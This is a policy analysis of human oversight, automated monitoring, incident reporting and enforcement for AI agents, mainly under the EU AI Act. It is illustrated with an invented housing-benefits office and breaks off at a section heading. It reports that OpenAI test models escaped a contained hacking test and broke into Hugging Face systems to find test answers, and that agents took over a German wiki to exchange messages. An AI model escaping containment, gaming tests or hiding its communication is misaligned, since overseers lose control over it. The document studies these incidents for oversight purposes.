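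A larger disagreement is over whether to use agents for important work at all. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They still ask for human approval of high-impact actions, partly because an agent given a harmless task may take riskier actions along the way. IMDA accepts riskier uses if the controls are good enough, and its case studies include a payroll agent and one that helps a private bank check where clients' money came from. The cybersecurity agencies put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, while IMDA asks organisations to weigh the risks against the benefits. A public office that holds thousands of people's income records should probably begin with the stricter advice, even though it rules out many of the most labour-saving uses.

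### One task, step by step

Suppose the housing office goes ahead anyway and has an agent follow up missing or contradictory documents in the ten claims that the screening tool flags each day. The office might set these rules:

| Step | Can the office undo it? | Must a person approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and search the claimant's earlier files | Nothing to undo | No, but the agent can open only that claimant's records |
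| Send a standard request for a document | No | Once, when the team leader approves the wording |
| Send any other message | No | **Yes, every time** |
| Save the document that the claimant sends | Yes | No, but the agent cannot overwrite older files |
| Change the recorded income or rent | Partly | **Yes, every time** |
| Release a payment | Rarely | **Yes, every time** |
| Refuse or close a claim | Only after a delay that may cost someone a home | **Yes, every time** |
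| Delete a file or log entry | No | The agent has no permission to do this |

IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Approving the wording once, rather than each message, is looser and seems acceptable only if the agent can fill in nothing except the claimant's name and the missing document.

If the agent handles ten claims a day and takes 40 actions on each, it will take 400 actions a day. A caseworker who spent two minutes reviewing each action would need more than thirteen hours. Under the rules above, the caseworker approves only the payment or refusal that ends each claim, plus perhaps three changed figures and two unusual messages a day. Those 15 approvals take an hour at four minutes each. The caseworker reviews fewer than 4 percent of the agent's actions, including every payment and refusal.

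IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk. A caseworker can check a request such as "Change monthly income from €1,900 to €1,650, based on the March payslip; support rises by €80" against one document, but she would be tempted to approve three pages of log entries without checking them. If no caseworker is available, the software should block the action by default.

Dayos, a company that automates office software, gave IMDA an example from its own IT support. The company scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. About 60 percent of requests fell into the lowest tier, which includes password resets. For these, the agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems,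 the agent works out the cause but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

The scheme is sensible, but Dayos puts requests for access in the lowest tier because it regards them as fully reversible. If the agent grants access by mistake, the company can withdraw it, but someone may already have read confidential information such as a salary list. Organisations that sort actions this way should ask whether they can undo the consequences as well as the action.

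### How often people approve

The best-known figures on approvals come from programmers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. In February 2026 it had reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps (human in the loop) to supervising the work (human on the loop). Benefits staff may not behave the same way, and probably should not, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

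An approval rate of 93 percent doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two users each approve 93 percent. A careful user might refuse all 20 harmful requests, along with 50 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently, while a careless user might refuse 70 at random and stop only one or two of the harmful ones.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or a very short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. These measures are useful warnings, but they can't establish whether rubber-stamping is happening. The office would learn more by extending its blind second check of overturned cases to a sample of approved requests. The experiments on automation bias suggest that it should not assume the result will be good.

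The figure suggests that most requests for permission make no difference to what the agent does. Each one still takes some attention, so an organisation should require approval only where a refusal is both plausible and important. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, reduced the load on its staff by letting coding agents run some commands in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little damage.

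Letting one approval cover many actions also reduces the number of requests. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reading a file needs no approval, permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a particular command can be permanent. But the cybersecurity agencies warn that attackers can exploit an old permission that the system never checks again. CodeBuddy partly addresses this by asking again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for example because someone has added an instruction that writes an unexpected file. Because people tire of repeated checks, it makes sense to have software check every action against the rules and ask a person only when something has changed.

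### Planning oversight before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the most important human work has to happen before the agent starts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each action would use up the time she hoped to save, but if she only reviews patterns once a month, she may find out too late that the agent has been telling journalists about unpublished results.

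She should instead write a "normative agenda", the paper's term for a set of rules, limits, values and conditions for calling her in. After the agent has acted within this agenda, she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, then improves the agenda before the next round. The idea builds on Sheridan's account of a supervisor's five tasks: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, and close monitoring would defeat the purpose of an agent. Baum and colleagues therefore shift the effort towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

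Managers also delegate work this way, but they rely on employees to understand much that nobody wrote down. A new assistant learns from colleagues that the group doesn't discuss unpublished work, and her boss can ask whether she understands why that matters. An agent lacks this background, and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves later, so its user has to explain the broader reasons for her instructions. Baum and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way perfectly but ignores its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly.

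For the housing office's agent, the agenda might read:

> Contact only the claimant, never an employer, landlord or relative. Send no more than two reminders, a week apart. Do not advise anyone on what they are entitled to. Hand the claim to a caseworker the same day if a reply mentions eviction, illness, a complaint or a lawyer, or if you are unsure what it means. Stop all work if more than five claimants in a day report a wrong message.

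The office can enforce some of these rules with software, by restricting the agent's email account to the claimant's address and counting the reminders. Other rules depend on the agent's judgment, such as recognising that a message about "having to be out by Friday" refers to an eviction. The office should test how the agent applies those rules to old correspondence before launch, and check a sample of the replies that the agent did not hand over.

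A Hong Kong company, Terminal 3, told IMDA how it sets such limits for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential specifying which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The ceiling is total base salaries plus a margin, so it alone would not stop errors smaller than the margin. With salaries of $1 million and a 5 percent margin, for example, the agent could overpay by $50,000 without exceeding the ceiling.

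An agenda can't cover everything an agent might do because nobody can foresee it all, the same problem that limits advance approval of software updates. Baum and colleagues consider the risk that an agenda creates only an illusion of control. They present it as an addition to intervention during use, and it specifies when the agent must hand over to a person. They also argue that the person who set the agent to work must answer for what it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Their account is philosophical and doesn't test whether writing agendas reduces harm. Agendas are still the most practical of the available approaches for work with hundreds of small steps, but they would be of little use unless someone read the logs and revised the rules.

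### Automated monitors that refer cases to people

Most organisations need a way to monitor an agent while it works, between the plan and the later inspection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its *Technical primer* (2026) on 2 December. The primer uses "monitorability" to mean how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI says that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make the most advanced models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

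The monitor is now often a language model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June to look for harmful requests from users. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. In tests on Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others.

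These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so the method could find a larger or smaller share of all misuse. If a service had a million conversations a day and the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of them, the monitor would flag 780 of those and 1 percent of the rest, or 9,990. About one flag in fourteen would match the stronger classifier's judgment. At two minutes each, reading all the flags would take about 360 hours a day. The priority score makes human review feasible because reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

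IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale", but it treats automated monitoring as a complement to human oversight, with some human review in proportion to the risk. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious alert should pause the agent until a person has reviewed it. DTA allows human-on-the-loop oversight as an alternative to human-in-the-loop oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to monitor and stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't require anyone to check each output, except for biometric matches.

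An automated monitor can therefore be part of human oversight, but a person must stay in charge of it. Someone must choose what it looks for and how sensitive it is, receive its alerts in time to act, and have the power to stop the agent. Someone must also check a random sample of the cases it did not flag, as the office already does with the screening tool.

The answer is different where the law protects an individual decision. If the housing agent refused a claim by itself and the monitor raised no alert, no person would have taken part in the refusal, so it would almost certainly fall under EU privacy law's limits on fully automated decisions. Caseworkers' review of 1 percent of other people's claims would not help this claimant. The office should keep its rule that a person approves every refusal, however good the monitor becomes.

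### Monitoring by the developers of general-purpose models

A housing office that uses an AI agent can monitor that agent, but it can't see how the underlying model behaves for millions of other users. Only the model's developer can do that, but Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on post-market monitoring, applies to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models as such. The Act sets separate duties for the most powerful models to address "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread across the EU. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

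The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

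Signatories commit to gathering information after a model's release that could show whether a risk they had judged acceptable no longer is. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, providing anonymous channels for reporting problems, rewarding people who find faults, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Developers can also search public forums and software repositories to see how people use the model. A company that lets anyone download its model depends heavily on such outside evidence, because it has no logs of what people do with their own copies.

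Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's assessment. This is one of the code's more valuable provisions, because a developer has reasons not to search thoroughly for faults in its own product.

Developers put the results into a safety report on each model and send it to the EU's AI Office, which supervises them. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that its conclusions no longer hold, for example because users have found a way to make the model do something it could not do in tests. They must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Britain has no equivalent requirement. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*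 (2026) proposes to develop good practice with the industry and states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The code's monitoring commitments give the housing office little direct protection because they concern catastrophes, and a model that regularly misread payslips would pose no systemic risk in the code's sense. The developer might never hear about these errors, and the company that built the agent might not know that the developer had changed the model. The office can reduce its risk by extending its contract terms on software updates to changes in the underlying model, and by repeating its test on past claims before it accepts a new model.

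## Suspending, correcting and reporting

When an organisation finds a fault in a high-risk AI system, the EU AI Act gives the first duties to the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on the market. These duties apply even if the system has not yet harmed anyone and the deployer does not know the cause of the risk.

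If the provider then has reason to think that its system falls short of the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall covers the copies that customers already have. For software that runs over the internet, a recall and a remote switch-off have much the same effect. The provider must also tell its other customers. If there is a risk, it must investigate the cause with the deployer that reported the problem and tell the authority what it found and did.

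If the failure is a "serious incident", Article 73 also requires the provider to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. In the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

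A provider must generally report an incident within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. Within these limits, the provider must report immediately once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, although for a death a suspicion is enough. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the first report may be incomplete, so a company need not finish its investigation before reporting.

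### The housing tool, day by day

Suppose the invented housing office opens its scheme to self-employed people in 2028, when the duties apply, and the tool's maker has 30 offices as customers. Over four weeks, the tool handles about 200 claims from self-employed people and gets 120 of them wrong before the analyst notices.

| Day | Housing office | Software company | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
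| 1 | Switches the tool off for self-employed claimants; tells the company and the authority | Saves an untouched copy of the version in use | Receives the warning |
| 2 | Caseworkers start on the 120 claims, about 30 hours of work | Compares the office's logs with its training data | |
| 3 | Stops the routine deletion of old logs | Finds that it trained the tool only on employees' payslips; blocks self-employed claims at all 30 offices and explains why | Receives the findings |
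| 6 | Discovers that a tenant whose money came late has lost her flat and is in hospital; tells the company first, then the authority | Judges a causal link reasonably likely and sends a short first report | Has seven days to take appropriate measures |
| 9 | Learns that the tenant has died and tells both | Updates its report | |
| 30 | Tests the corrected version on past claims | Supplies that version and a full report | Reviews the report |
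| 37 | Switches the tool back on for self-employed claimants, with a caseworker checking every result for a month | Collects the results | |

If the company had waited until it was certain, its deadline for reporting the hospital case would have been day 21. The death would have brought that deadline forward to day 19.

The company saves a copy on the first day because, until it has informed the authorities, Article 73 bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If an engineer fixed the payslip reader overnight, even in good faith, nobody could then reproduce the original fault.

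The Act sets no test for resuming use after a suspension, so the office needs its own. It could test the new version on the 200 claims from the first four weeks, provided the company did not train it on them. A sample of that size would probably reveal an error rate of 8 percent instead of the promised 4. None of these three articles requires the office to tell the other delayed tenants what happened or to compensate them. That depends on benefits law and on what the office believes it owes them.

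### When the harm is indirect

The tool flagged a valid claim, the office was slow to check the flag, the landlord lost patience and the tenant fell ill. The tool did not evict anyone, so whether the company must report depends on how broadly "indirectly" is interpreted.

The European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents in September 2025. The draft counts harm as indirect when a person acts on a wrong output and that action causes the harm, as when a doctor relies on a faulty reading of a scan and gives the wrong treatment. A human decision between the output and the harm therefore does not remove the duty to report. The tenant's illness is probably reportable on this reading, although a company could argue that the link is too remote because the landlord never saw the tool's output. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious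 AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the draft also covers harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the company could not avoid reporting by arguing that the office had used the tool on the wrong claimants.

The draft is much narrower on fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman, a provider would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as credit scoring that excludes people from certain districts. This spares regulators a report for every wrong decision. But if 30 offices using the same system each wrongly delayed four disabled tenants, only the provider could add up the 120 cases. The threshold therefore works only if providers collect reports of small failures from all their customers.

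The draft limits duplicate reporting in industries that already report incidents under other laws. For example, EU rules on critical services can require an electricity company to report a disrupted supply within 24 hours. The company would report the disruption under the AI Act only if fundamental rights were involved, for instance because its AI cut off poorer areas first. The Act itself has a similar limit for medical devices.

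The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. Latham & Watkins expected one to apply from 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives as the date the reporting duty starts. But Article 73, like the duty to monitor, has little to apply to until the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect. Providers would benefit from having the final text before then because the threshold of "serious" is hard to apply uniformly, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out.

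### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

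In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face caught it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

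There were signs before the intrusion. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the affected internal service offline and revoked the agents' access. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion began four days later. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

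OpenAI had monitoring that raised alarms and staff who looked into them, but it apparently lacked a firm rule about which findings must stop a test and what evidence would allow the test to restart. The housing office has to close the same gap with its restart test. Stopping for every odd event would slow research considerably, but unexplained internet access in a test meant to run without it seems a reasonable ground for stopping.

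The sequence also shows that reporting deadlines give a company with weak monitoring more time than one with good monitoring, because they run from the moment the company becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI became aware on 19 July, the code's five days ended on 24 July, and it had no deadline during the week before 19 July.

#### What the EU knew

Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from "a company blog post". However, an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public.

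Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office, so that much is fairly well established. The evidence for the timing is the official's statement. Both statements could be true if the AI Office knew first and Parliament found out when the public did. In that case, Benifei's complaint is about what the Commission passes on, and the Act does not require the Commission to announce such reports.

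OpenAI's public account grew in stages. OpenAI (2026) first published a blog post with preliminary findings. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, then quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. A week after its first post, OpenAI added that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved, which was never meant for release, and that the models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) also reports a two-week halt to the development and testing of advanced models.

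Publication had at least one benefit. According to Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records days after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed incidents too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A confidential report to a regulator would probably not have prompted that review so quickly.

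#### Did the law require a report?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the intrusion therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and that it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

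Two models took part, the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption is harder to invoke for a model already on sale, so OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting if the prototype had acted alone. It makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on whether a model is on sale. Hugging Face suffered the same damage whichever model did it, and regulators most need to hear about the least-tested models. Legislators could fix this by ending the exemption whenever a test affects systems outside the developer's control.

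The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced on 23 July that cites the Hugging Face case, has a similar gap. It would require reports of a short list of events, but only outside "structured testing", according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The hacked company may have clearer duties than the developer whose model hacked it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* rules.

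### How other reporting systems work

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since made them compulsory too. Older reporting systems for cars and medical devices cover AI in those products.

| System | What triggers a report | Who receives it | What becomes public |
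|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a likely link to a high-risk AI system | The national authority, which notifies the Commission | No public register |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No public register |
| Australia's AI technical standard, Statement 39 | An incident in a federal agency's system | The agency's own staff | The statement creates no public register |
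| US crash reports for automated vehicles | A crash above a set severity with the system on at impact or shortly before | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Data on individual crashes, with some details withheld |
| US medical-device reports | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | The FDA; hospitals report some injuries to the manufacturer | A searchable database of individual reports |
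| California's frontier AI law | Injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

Statement 39 covers resolving incidents, and the overview page *Monitor* sets the aim of promptly correcting outputs that do not fit a system's intended purpose. An agency could fully comply with the statement without any other agency learning from the failure.

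The American crash rule has the most practical trigger. Under NHTSA's order, the company checks whether the system was on within 30 seconds of impact and how bad the crash was, and does not have to decide whether the software caused it. Under Article 73, the provider has to judge whether its own product probably caused the harm, which it has a strong incentive to doubt. A comparable rule for the housing tool would require a report whenever a claimant received an eviction notice within 60 days of a flag. Many of those notices would have nothing to do with the tool, but a company could not avoid reporting them by disputing the cause.

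Medical-device manufacturers must also report near misses, such as a malfunction that hurt nobody but could hurt someone if it happened again. The AI Act never mentions near misses. Hennis (2026) observes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code of Practice does mention them, but only as something for developers to consider in their own risk assessments.

California developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face intrusion might not have been reportable. Nobody was injured, and deception by a model counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

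### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

Reports reach regulators only if somebody notices the failure and chooses to send one. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. Compulsory reports can still omit the most important facts. In 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian after a collision. The company's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

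AI developers are also hard to check. In September 2026, outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it. OpenAI said that its agents had performed harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

The record is even less clear for a German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson said on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to mean the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported that incident. A public list with a date and one line per report would show whether it had. The regulator also lacks basic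 figures. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.

Duplicate reports inflate the count. A vehicle's manufacturer and its operator may both report the same crash to NHTSA. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has one entry for the July intrusion, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, and another from a week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, as well as the one on OpenAI's response. Anyone counting entries would count one intrusion two or three times. A shared reference number for each event would prevent this if the first organisation to report passed it on.

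Even a complete list of reports without duplicates would not show which system is safer, because comparing incident rates also requires the number of uses. NHTSA's crash data do not include the miles each company's vehicles drove, and the FDA warns that its reports cannot establish how often a device fails. Suppose the housing tool's maker files 12 serious-incident reports in a year. If 30 offices each use the tool for 200 claims a day over 250 working days, it handles 1.5 million claims, so the rate is 8 reports per million. A rival with two offices of the same size files only three reports, but from 100,000 claims, so its rate is 30 per million. That is nearly four times as high, although three reports are too few to rule out chance.

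A higher rate can also come from better monitoring. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data after a crash will know of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Regulators could allow for this by asking providers to also report how many times customers used the system and how many of those uses somebody checked. The housing tool's maker already has both numbers in its logs and audits.

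## How the duties are enforced

Incident reports improve AI systems only if someone has the power to make the responsible organisations act on them. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities will have that power over most high-risk AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office already has it over general-purpose models. US federal agencies largely oversee their own compliance. The best-known decided cases come from privacy, consumer-protection and vehicle-safety law, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027.

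### What a failure can cost under the AI Act

Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fines. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, oversight failures and monitoring failures lead to fines by different routes.

| Failure | Who pays | Articles involved | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can override or stop the system | Provider | 14, through 16 | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
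| No working post-market monitoring | Provider | 72, through 17 and 16 | The same |
| Untrained overseers, or nobody monitoring | Deployer | 26 | The same |
| False or incomplete answers to an authority | Whoever gave them | 99 | €7.5 million or 1 percent |

For a large company, the maximum is whichever of the two figures is higher.

The monitoring duty is enforced indirectly. Article 99 does not list Article 72, but it does list Article 16, which requires a provider to have a quality management system. Under Article 17, that system must include post-market monitoring that the provider sets up, carries out and maintains. A company that wrote a monitoring plan and then ignored it would therefore risk the full fine. A single late incident report is harder to punish this way, because Article 17 requires only a reporting procedure, and a company can have one but fail to follow it. Member states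 can cover such cases in national law, since they must set penalties for any infringement of the Act.

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems as well as models, mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, a breach of "any applicable provision" can lead to the €15 million or 3 percent fine, so the Office can directly punish a failure to monitor. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies. Neglected monitoring is therefore simpler to punish in a chatbot company than in a hospital supplier, and it is hard to see why it should be.

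Small and medium-sized companies face whichever figure is lower. If the maker of the hypothetical housing tool has an annual turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine for neglecting oversight or monitoring is €300,000. The amendment extended most of this relief to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the usual size limit. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million saw its maximum fine for the same failures fall from €15 million to €3.6 million.

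Each EU member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a city housing office that assigned nobody to monitor its AI tool might avoid a fine that a bank would face for the same failure. Fining a city takes money from local services, but without fines, the pressure to comply has to come from orders and bad publicity.

When authorities set a fine, they must consider how many people suffered harm, whether the organisation reported the problem itself, how well it cooperated and what it did to limit the damage. The housing office switched the tool off for self-employed claimants and warned the authority on the first day, which would count in its favour.

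### Inspections and orders by national authorities

Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision on the complaint. A person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can also require the deployer to explain the system's role in that decision, and the explanation may reveal grounds for a complaint.

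The EU's general law on product checks lets authorities inspect premises without warning and buy products under a false identity. The AI Act also gives them access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code.

If an authority has good reason to think that the housing tool presents a risk, and finds that the team leader's switch does not work, it must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the tool within a set period of no more than 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the tool in its own country and notify the others. The ban counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country objects within three months. If either objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide, and the tool could stay on sale in other countries during that time.

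Article 82 may be more useful for human oversight than the fines. It lets an authority order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the housing tool's screen met every requirement but trained caseworkers still missed most of the tool's errors, the authority could act if it showed that a risk existed, without proving that the company had broken a rule.

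Enforcement depends on authorities with staff who can examine an AI system. Gao reports from a European Parliament briefing that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance. All 27 should have done so by August 2025. Hiring people who can test a credit-scoring model takes longer than naming a contact point. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives the slower countries more time. The Commission's first report on whether the authorities have enough money and staff is due in August 2028, eight months after the duties for listed uses begin.

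### The AI Office and the developers of general-purpose models

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers since 2 August 2026. It can act on its own monitoring, an alert from its scientific panel, or a complaint from a company that builds on a model. For instance, the housing tool's maker could complain if a model developer refused to supply the documentation the Act requires. Gao also describes a complaints tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

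The Commission, acting through the Office, can ask a developer for documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model and demand access, including to source code. It can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with these requests risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

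The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Somewhat oddly, the Act attaches no such condition to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would surely expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be true. The article on general-purpose models does not offer that choice, so a developer that relied on the title and didn't answer could be fined.

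Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this was the first use of the new powers. She said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies were involved. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 and dates the requests to 1 September, which is more likely the day the news spread.

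The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said in October that the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted the requests.

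The unit that uses these powers is small: Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36 people in July. It has more than 30 companies to question, which leaves about one person per company even if the unit does nothing else. The Commission will probably have to use its power to appoint outside experts to evaluate models.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU could recall AI models in extreme cases and that the Act was "fully enforced". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a possible recall to specific incidents before. The Act is fully enforced for general-purpose models at most, since the maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, still has no duty under it to let anyone override the tool.

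### Self-policing in Washington and small fines in Seoul

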